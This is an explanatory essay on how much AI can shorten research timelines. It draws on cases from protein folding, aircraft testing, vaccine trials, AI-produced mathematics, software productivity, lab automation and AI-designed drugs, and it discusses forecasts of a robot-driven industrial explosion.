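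DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades and placed in a public archive. AlphaFold also used the genetic sequences of many related proteins. It replaced later measurements by learning from earlier ones. It is much less reliable on questions that the archive hardly covers, such as whether a single mutation will make a protein fall apart. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

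Aircraft designers have replaced tests more gradually. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Physicists know the equations for airflow, but calculating every eddy around an aircraft would take far too much computing power, so engineers use approximations that they have adjusted to fit measurements. These approximations work well at cruising speed but much less well near a stall, when the air breaks away from the wing.

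Boeing still flew the 787 for 20 months before regulators certified it, and those flights didn't reveal every fault. The aircraft used large lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. Two did in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and regulators grounded the aircraft.

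Nuclear weapons look like the strongest case for replacing tests with calculation. The United States stopped its test explosions after September 1992, and for the next three decades its laboratories certified the weapons every year without exploding any. They relied on simulations, experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and records from more than 1,000 earlier tests. To find out how plutonium ages, they added a faster-decaying form to samples, which made them age many times faster than usual. This is the kind of quicker test that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But the laboratories mostly maintained designs they had already tested, and they planned a newer warhead, the W93, around components similar to tested ones.

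The same community had much less success with a new problem. In 2009 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, finished a giant laser for fusing hydrogen in tiny capsules. The laboratory's simulations predicted that the fuel would ignite, and it aimed to achieve ignition by 2012, but the energy released fell far short. Researchers needed another ten years of experiments and redesign before a capsule released more energy than the laser had delivered to it, in December 2022.

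### What did the COVID-19 vaccines shorten?

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published. It could work so fast because researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had already found how to hold that virus's spike protein in a useful shape. Not every step went faster, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, eleven months later, on December 11.

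| Step | What happened in 2020 | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Some ran alongside the first tests in people | Overlapped |
| Successive trial phases | Companies combined them or started the next one early | Overlapped |
| Mass production | Began before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked | Overlapped |
| Interval between doses | 21 days (Pfizer-BioNTech) or 28 days (Moderna) | Kept its length |
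| Waiting for volunteers to fall ill | Trials enrolled 30,000 to 44,000 people during a pandemic | Shortened |
| Safety follow-up | Half the volunteers had to reach two months after their last dose | Kept its length |

Governments made the overlaps possible by paying for doses that they might have had to throw away. The safety follow-up and the interval between doses were not shortened, and they set the earliest possible date. Even if Pfizer and BioNTech had enrolled everyone in a single day, these two steps would have taken about twelve weeks. The large trial took less than seventeen weeks, from its start in late July to the application for authorisation in November, so faster thinking could have saved very little of that time.

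The pandemic shortened the wait for infections in vaccine trials. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial's main result, 162 of about 18,000 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the companies would have needed ten times as many volunteers or a much longer trial. Rare side effects took longer to detect. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one in 50,000 younger adults. By the rule n ≈ 3/p, where p is the risk per person and n is the number of people vaccinated, a trial would have to vaccinate about 150,000 younger adults to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Doctors noticed the problem only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

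Researchers can also shorten a trial by using a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For HIV drugs, the amount of virus in the blood works well and lets researchers judge a treatment within months instead of waiting for patients to become ill or die. Other surrogates have failed badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died within an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 taking the placebo.

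Torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, shows that even a well-tested surrogate measure can fail. Trials of statins had shown that lowering LDL, or "bad", cholesterol prevents heart attacks. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25 percent and raised "good" cholesterol by about 70 percent. Pfizer stopped the final trial in December 2006 because 93 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 59 in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, and probably did other harm that researchers could not detect from cholesterol readings. The statin trials had shown only the effect of lowering cholesterol with statins, and torcetrapib worked in a different way.

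Researchers can also infect volunteers deliberately, which can produce results from a few hundred people because a large share of them catch the disease. In a London study in 2021, about half of 36 young volunteers caught COVID-19 after researchers put the virus in their noses. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, fewer than 1 percent of the placebo group fell ill over several months. American regulators approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 mainly on evidence from a deliberate infection study, in which the vaccine protected about 90 percent of volunteers after ten days and 80 percent after three months. Researchers still had to wait three months to learn how well the protection lasted. The method is unsuitable for diseases that doctors can't treat, and researchers learn little about old or sick people from healthy young volunteers. Preparation also takes time. The London study began three months after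 regulators had authorised the first vaccines, because the researchers first had to prepare a safe supply of the virus and get ethical approval.

### Does new territory always need new tests?

These cases support a rule that simulation can replace tests within the range of data already gathered, while work outside that range needs new tests. AlphaFold, wing design and the old warheads were within the range. The laser capsules, the 787's batteries and torcetrapib were outside it, as were the CAR-T cells that Teslo describes, which killed cancer in the laboratory but at first failed in patients.

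Calculation can sometimes replace a full test of something new, if researchers already know the laws that govern it and can work out the few effects that matter. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having exploded one like it, though its designers had tested how the uranium behaved in smaller experiments. In 2015 physicists detected gravitational waves from two merging black holes, and the signal matched calculations from Einstein's equations, although nobody had observed such a merger before. But such a calculation can go wrong if it misjudges a single effect. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they had treated as almost inert added to the explosion.

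"New territory" should therefore mean new mechanisms or conditions, not just new objects. The rule could still become true by definition, because whenever a prediction succeeds, a defender can say the case was within the known range. To prevent this, a forecaster has to decide beforehand whether a project is in new territory, for example by asking whether anyone has tested the same mechanism in the same kind of system.

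If the rule holds, better reasoning could greatly reduce n, the number of rounds in W = n × w, but one round would remain. A project that now needs three successive four-year trials might succeed on the first attempt and wait four years instead of twelve. Getting below four years would require a faster trial or enough trust in a prediction to act without a trial. That trust depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A company might sell a new glue based on a simulation long before a regulator would approve a vaccine that way.

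Drugs that act on the body in a way no earlier drug has would be a good test of the rule. Suppose an AI chose ten of them for human trials and eight reached the market. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and at that rate the chance of eight or more successes is less than one in a million. Such a result would show that reasoning can go well beyond existing human data, at least in medicine.

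This test would take as long as the trials it might make unnecessary. A faster test could be modeled on the protein contest. Companies finish many trials months before they publish the results, and an AI could submit its predictions before publication. A high score on drugs with new mechanisms could then be evidence against the rule within a year or two, although the AI would have avoided only the wait for data that other people had already collected.

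## Which fields has AI sped up so far?

MacAskill, Moorhouse and Benjamin Jones all expect AI to speed up mathematics and software more than drug development. A testable version is that AI will speed up a field sooner if people can check the field's results quickly and cheaply. Developers train AI systems by having them attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers, which works best when a program can check the answers. Quick checks also let researchers discard a trained system's mistakes without waiting for an experiment. By November 2026 there was evidence on this from mathematics, software, laboratory work and medicine.

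### Mathematics

Proving a theorem takes no lab equipment, but checking the proof has usually been slow. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. A computer can check a proof if someone first rewrites it in Lean, a programming language in which every step is explicit. Until recently, that rewriting was tedious work for experts.

AI made checking mathematical proofs much faster during 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that Meta's attempt in May to translate 26 textbooks into a form computers can check was full of errors. In September Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. The speed of checking in a field can therefore change, and a forecaster who ranked fields by it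 in early 2025 might well have put research mathematics among the slow ones.

What AI can prove changed just as much. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 43 very hard problems with known answers, and a program marks the responses. The Chinese outlet QbitAI puts the best score at about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025. OpenAI claims 98 percent in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026. The two scores are for different versions of the set, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven others in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to part of it. Because the answers were already known, even a perfect score would be little evidence that AI can do research.

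Epoch AI built a harder test from the open problems of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the catalogue, picked 68 that were both important and unsolved in August 2026. Models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. Four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

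With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The scores probably understate how well the models can find proofs, because translating a proof into Lean can take more work than writing it. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year with an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

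Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release.

### What did OpenAI's 722 manuscripts prove?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. The figures below also come from that paper, except for the counts of full solutions and Lean proofs, which are calculated from its percentages.

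| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a claimed result | 372 | 9% of those given |
| Claimed full solutions | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn within four days | 3 | 0.4% of the 722 |
| Manuscripts repaired within four days | 14 | 2% of the 722 |

Quanta Magazine reports a lower share with Lean proofs, about a third. By either figure, most of the results hadn't been checked by machine when they were released. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones (quoted in Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

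The three-hour average also leaves out the model's failed attempts. If each of those took as long, the model worked for more than thirty hours per result. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised questions. If it did, the 9 percent success rate is weak evidence of how often it would solve problems chosen by somebody else.

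Errors can spread from one manuscript to others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. One of the most important claims in the release is about whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. That claim depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

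The best-supported major result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that there are no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. The Lean statement of this result is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so a mathematician can easily see that the computer has verified the right claim. An outsider has repeated the check.

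That is harder to see in other cases, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the one they care about. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and translating and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then compared the code with the written paper and reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the paper claims more than the code proves in places, so the code doesn't verify the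 paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the rules of another $1 million prize explicitly exclude. If the post is right, the prize problem is still open even if the computer checked every line correctly.

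Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think that even a flawless check of the proofs would not be enough. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and using it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the October release and conclude that large numbers of unread proofs will use up the limited attention of the people who could make sense of them. The objection is weaker if other AI systems can build on the proofs, which some of the October manuscripts already do. It is stronger for anyone waiting for practical benefits. In *The Mathocalypse*, an enthusiastic response to the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expects some to follow if people come to understand the ideas.

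AI has therefore sped up theorem proving, but these counts don't give a value for s, the speed-up in T = W + C/s. Calculating s would require knowing how long mathematicians would have taken to solve the same problems without AI. Some had been open for decades, and others may have been open only because nobody had tried them.

### Software and AI research

Software has a better measure of speed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool they studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

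| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is a tighter bottleneck than the elasticity of 0.5 implied by Amdahl's law.

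They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps weren't much good or people hadn't found them yet.

The study was observational. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and someone about to start a big project has a reason to adopt one then. The researchers reduced this problem by matching on the previous twelve weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could judge quality only from ratings and downloads, and they had no data on the software that companies write for their own use. The paper dates from May 2026, so it does not cover the models that did so well in mathematics that autumn.

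Measurements of AI research show the same pattern, though they come from a company reporting on itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. But it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

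A company that worked 1.8 times as fast because of AI could report the same finding. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and its staff and computing power change from month to month, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate. Still, a company whose AI leads a quarter of the work and whose pace has not doubled closely resembles the GitHub developers. Writing and testing a piece of code takes minutes, whereas finding out whether an idea improves a large model can require a long training run.

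### Laboratory work

The best-designed study of AI in the laboratory found no clear effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt practical tasks in synthetic biology, using either AI chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. The researchers preregistered the trial, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

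Those percentages represent four of 77 people and five of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from a 78 percent fall in the completion rate to almost a tripling. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though chance could also explain that gap. Earlier studies of this kind had involved ten people or fewer.

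The trial measured whether AI helps beginners do practical work, not whether it helps experienced scientists discover things faster, and its models were more than a year old by late 2026. Still, the trial illustrates how slow feedback limits how useful advice is. A programmer can try a chatbot's bug fix within seconds, but someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a suggestion was wrong.

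With robots, lab work depends less on the skill of the person doing it. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes and heats powders to make new inorganic materials, analyses the products with X-rays and uses software to choose the next recipe. In 2023 its creators reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work.

In 2024 Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the published X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, in which different metal atoms are mixed at random over the same positions. In the predicted materials each metal has its own regular positions, and the automated analysis had trouble telling the two arrangements apart. The A-Lab's leaders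 accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better but defended the claim that the robots had made the intended compounds.

Nobody disputes that the A-Lab's robots could make and heat samples without help, but identifying the samples was the weak point. If the critics are right, the lab sped up the production of powders but not the discovery of materials, because the quick check it relied on wasn't accurate enough.

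Some checks in biology are both quick and accurate. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds the laboratory tried more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients, and the companies say the best cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. The product was a glowing protein, so a machine could measure the yield by its light, which is about as close as biology gets to testing code by running it. However, the companies were reporting on their own work, and a recipe tuned to one protein may do less well with others.

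AI's contribution is harder to determine for a discovery that Anthropic announced on September 23, 2026. Reuters reported the company's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the *New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen said it had already been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, any estimate of the time Claude saved has to count those four years as part of the project. The same problem affects any discovery in which people did the slow experiments before anyone used AI.

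### Drugs that AI helped to design

Medicine has some of the slowest checks, so the prediction puts it among the last fields to speed up. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gives the fullest early count of trial results. By the end of 2023, 24 drugs discovered with AI had finished Phase I safety tests, and 21 (88 percent) had succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the ten that had finished Phase II tests of effectiveness, four had succeeded, which is about average.

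If these rates held and 58 percent of the drugs that reached Phase III succeeded there, as for drugs in general, about one in five would get through all three phases, roughly twice the usual rate. But the Phase II rate is based on only ten drugs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, which would put the overall figure between about 6 and 38 percent. The comparison may also overstate AI's advantage, because companies decide for themselves which drugs to call AI-discovered, and some of those drugs act on targets that earlier medicines had already shown to be promising.

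Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, shows how much of drug development AI can speed up. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to block and to design the molecule. The company says this took about 18 months and produced a candidate in early 2021. Results from a small Phase II trial in China appeared in *Nature Medicine* more than four years later, in June 2025. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial mainly tested safety, and groups this small can't establish that the drug works. Establishing that requires larger and longer trials, which AI has not shortened.

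The most advanced candidate is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule with software from Schrödinger that calculates how tightly drugs bind to their targets. Takeda later bought the drug and announced in December 2025 that the drug had met its main goals in two Phase III trials. Whether the software counts as AI is debatable, because much of it works from the laws of physics rather than patterns in data. The drug may be furthest along partly because psoriasis is visible on the skin, so doctors could judge the main results after 16 weeks.

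Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and pick out an existing compound as a potential treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Early results from a Phase II trial looked encouraging, but longer follow-up did not confirm them, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025. By the end of that year, no regulator had approved a drug designed by AI.

The evidence so far suggests that AI speeds up the search for molecules worth testing and perhaps makes those molecules more likely to be safe. It doesn't show that AI makes drugs more likely to work. Even if AI does, patients would see the difference only after several more years of trials, so the absence of approved drugs found with AI in 2025 is weak evidence about the AI systems of 2025.

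### Quick checks, money or data?

The prediction broadly holds. The largest gains have come in proofs and code, which a computer can check, and the smallest in medicine, where a check can take years. But companies have also invested heavily in AI for mathematics and software, and these fields have plenty of usable training data. Either fact might explain the pattern even if quick checks made no difference.

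Money clearly affected the timing in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing into the prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. With less rivalry, the same results might have come a year or two later. But money is a poor general explanation for which fields AI sped up first. Investors gave the drug-discovery company Xaira more than $1 billion when it launched in 2024, and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, raised $600 million in 2025. Both sums are far larger than what OpenAI spent on the prize problems, yet mathematics sped up first. Mathematicians also benefited from general-purpose models that had cost billions to develop, but biologists have been able to use those models too.

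Investment also depends partly on how easy the results are to check. *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article in the Czech business daily e15, argues that AI companies chose mathematics because a proof is either right or wrong and they can check it with Lean. They can then use the verified proofs to train the next model. If that is the reason, quick checks speed up a field partly by attracting money, and comparing fields can't fully separate the effect of quick checks from the effect of money.

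The availability of data is a stronger rival explanation. Demirer and colleagues themselves say that software was an early use of AI because code is highly structured and abundant. AI tools were speeding up programming by 2022, several years before they were solving important open problems in mathematics. If only ease of checking mattered, mathematics should have come first, since Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, whereas software tests can miss bugs. AlphaFold also fits the data explanation better. It succeeded in 2020 because biologists had built up a large public archive of protein structures, even though measuring a single structure could take months.

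The data explanation has to be about the quality of the data rather than the amount. Epoch gave the models 476,000 papers in pure mathematics for its Erdős test, while PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, lists more than 35 million articles. But biomedical papers are often hard to reproduce, and they rarely record experiments in enough detail for an AI system to learn from them as it learns from code. Quality depends partly on whether somebody can check the data. Lean also lets a company create good data by generating millions of proofs and keeping those that pass its checks.

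Comparing steps within one field separates the explanations better, because the companies and their budgets are largely the same. Programmers using AI write 17 times as many lines of code but publish only 1.3 times as many releases. Insilico took 18 months to find a drug candidate, then more than four years to reach published results from a small trial. In both cases the gain is largest where checking a result takes seconds or weeks and smallest where it takes months or years. Total investment in the field can't explain that difference. Data might explain some of it, since there are far more examples of code than of successful products.

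The comparison also suggests that the prediction is more reliable for steps than for whole fields. Biology includes both the glowing protein, whose yield a machine can measure from its light, and drugs that take years to test. A forecaster who treats all of biology as slow would fail to predict the protein result and might then expect the drugs too soon.

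## What can be said about the order in which effects arrive?

A forecaster can order whole inventions by what each one depends on, how long its tests take, and whether it needs approval or new machinery.

The order of two effects is most certain when one depends on the other, because faster thinking can't change that order. For example, nobody could build an atomic bomb before somebody had discovered nuclear fission. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Physicists then discover fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The real gap was six and a half years, but the order is the same.

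The hard part is telling a true prerequisite from a step that people only assume is necessary. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the chain folds, though such a prediction might seem to require understanding the folding process.

The length of tests matters most when two inventions are about equally well understood. Doctors could judge the psoriasis pill zasocitinib after 16 weeks, whereas osteoporosis trials follow patients for three to five years. If AI proposed a good drug for each disease on the same day, the psoriasis drug would very probably reach patients first. Each extra round of testing would widen the gap, because it would add months for the psoriasis drug and years for the osteoporosis drug.

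Software tends to arrive before machinery because copying it costs almost nothing. Waymo can download improved driving software to all of its roughly 4,000 cars. To run that software in 40,000 cars, it would need about 36,000 more cars, along with their sensors, depots and chargers.

Two genetically modified fish show how much the need for approval can affect when a product arrives. In December 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration decided not to regulate the GloFish, an aquarium fish that glows, because nobody eats it. Shops were selling it within weeks. A company also wanted to sell a fast-growing salmon as food. Scientists first produced it in 1989, but the agency did not approve it until 2015.

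These considerations can conflict. A program that diagnoses cancer is software but needs approval, while a warehouse robot is machinery but usually needs none. In such cases, the only way to predict which will arrive first is to estimate the waits for each and add them up.

### Why today's order can reverse

Suppose that technology A needs 18 years of thinking and two of waiting. It might be control software for a very complicated machine. Technology B, perhaps a drug that acts on a well-understood protein, needs five years of thinking and five of waiting. The formula T = W + C/s gives these times in years:

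| Speed-up of the thinking (s) | A: 2 + 18/s | B: 5 + 5/s | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 20 | 10 | B |
| 2 | 11 | 7.5 | B |
| 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | Neither |
| 10 | 3.8 | 5.5 | A |
| 100 | 2.2 | 5.1 | A |

Today B arrives ten years before A. With a tenfold speed-up, A arrives more than a year and a half before B. The two draw level when A's 13 extra years of thinking, divided by s, come to the same as the three years of waiting that A saves, which happens at

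s = (C_A − C_B) / (W_B − W_A) = (18 − 5) / (5 − 2) ≈ 4.3.

The order in which engineers now expect technologies to arrive therefore does not predict the order after a large speed-up. As s grows, the order of arrival approaches a ranking by waiting time alone.

If one project needs both more thinking and more waiting than another, it comes second at every value of s, provided that AI speeds up the thinking equally in both. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about the order of such pairs without knowing how much AI will speed up research.

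For other pairs, the ranking by waiting time holds only if s is large enough. Suppose A turns out to need 90 years of thinking instead of 18. It takes 11 years at s = 10, which puts it well after B, but only 2.9 years at s = 100, which still puts it first. So a big mistake about how hard a technology is can make the predicted order wrong at a moderate speed-up but matters little at a very large one.

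AI may also speed up thinking more in some fields than in others, as it has so far with proofs and code. If it made thinking ten times as fast for B but only three times as fast for A, B would take 5.5 years and A 8 years.

The order also depends on how much waiting remains when the AI arrives. If B's developers had already finished two of its five years of waiting by then, B would need another 3.5 years at s = 10, slightly less than A's 3.8. For this reason, most drugs in late trials when AI matches human researchers should reach patients before any drug that AI designs from scratch for the same kind of disease.

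### Will robots come after cleverer AI?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar forecast the order of effects for the whole physical economy. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in production once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start after AI's mental abilities have begun to grow very fast, and to be slower than that growth at first.

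They expect the later start because mental work is easier to automate than physical work. AI companies have plenty of records of mental work to train on, such as documents and meeting notes, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. Mental work can also be done entirely on computers. And a field like AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than all the world's manual jobs.

They give two reasons for the slower pace. One is that AI improves faster than robots. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. The efficiency of robots doubles perhaps every one to four years. These ranges overlap, so the argument depends on combining the two AI trends, which gives a doubling about every eight months.

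The other reason, the delay before robots can build more robots, seems stronger. As soon as a company has trained an AI system, it can run millions of copies. Manufacturers would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system.

Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do, advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories. This stage comes first because it requires no new kind of machine.

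They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would double it, better-run companies would triple it, and people who had lost office jobs and moved into manual work would double it again. Studies of differences between workers and between companies provide some support for the first two figures, but the third is a guess. The first doubling assumes that AI could make the average worker about as good as the best one in 700.

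A commenter thought the estimate might be much too low, because in some jobs the best people are many times better than average. It could also be too high, because making ten times as many cars takes ten times as much steel, and twice as many workers need more space to work in. Davidson and Hadshar allow for the fact that AI advice can't quickly improve a company's equipment, but they don't estimate how much new equipment and material the extra output would require.

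In the next stage, robots take over from the human workers. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole network can reproduce itself without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

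Davidson and Hadshar reach this figure in two ways. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, manufacturers need about two years to produce as much as they own. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to about a year or less, mainly because automated factories could run day and night and AI could manage them better.

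The other calculation, which they trust less, starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But multiplying robots that fast would soon require new factories, and building a factory in weeks would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to one to two years. Replacing the human designers and managers with AI might then halve it.

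Both calculations assume that all the output goes into making more robots. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors acknowledged that people today reinvest only about 20 percent of output. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long. The note also gives its main estimate as about a year in the body but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder used another method and got a doubling time of roughly a year.

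Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster over time as manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply. They have no reliable data for robots, but by analogy with other industries they guess that the number will have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, nine doublings take about five and a quarter years and produce 512 times as many robots. If the first doubling takes five years, all nine take about 26 years.

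The difference hardly affects the claim that robots will come after cleverer AI, but it affects everything that depends on robots. Davidson and Hadshar point out that some research may not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because it needs physical equipment for its experiments. Particle physics could be an example if a larger accelerator only becomes affordable with robots.

The final stage is nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar argue that once full-size machines can't be built any faster, engineers will make smaller ones, because small things can reproduce more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

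The animals show that such fast copying is physically possible. But fruit flies can't make the other things an economy needs, such as power stations, so Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that a small machine could both copy itself quickly and make, or help make, everything else in a modern economy. They first called "days or weeks" an upper limit on speed. After a commenter objected that engineers might do better than evolution, one of them accepted that the true limit could be faster or slower.

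Other assumptions affect all three stages. Davidson and Hadshar assume that nobody decides to stop, though they say people could. They also guess that raw materials won't run short, because people have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. They rightly want more research on this, because past economies never had to double every year. Finally, they assume that AI is as good as the best humans at mental work, but no better.

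Forecasters who expect stronger AI can agree on the order of effects and still disagree about the gap between them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks superintelligent systems would pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him. The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful. He argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that an extraordinarily intelligent system in a data centre might lack the abilities needed to transform the economy immediately.

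The country that leads in one stage may not lead in the next. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level AI but still become the dominant industrial power.

### What could upset the order?

A technology expected later could arrive first if there is a shortcut to it. Davidson and Hadshar mention that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before any industrial explosion. The world would then largely skip the stage of full-size robot factories.

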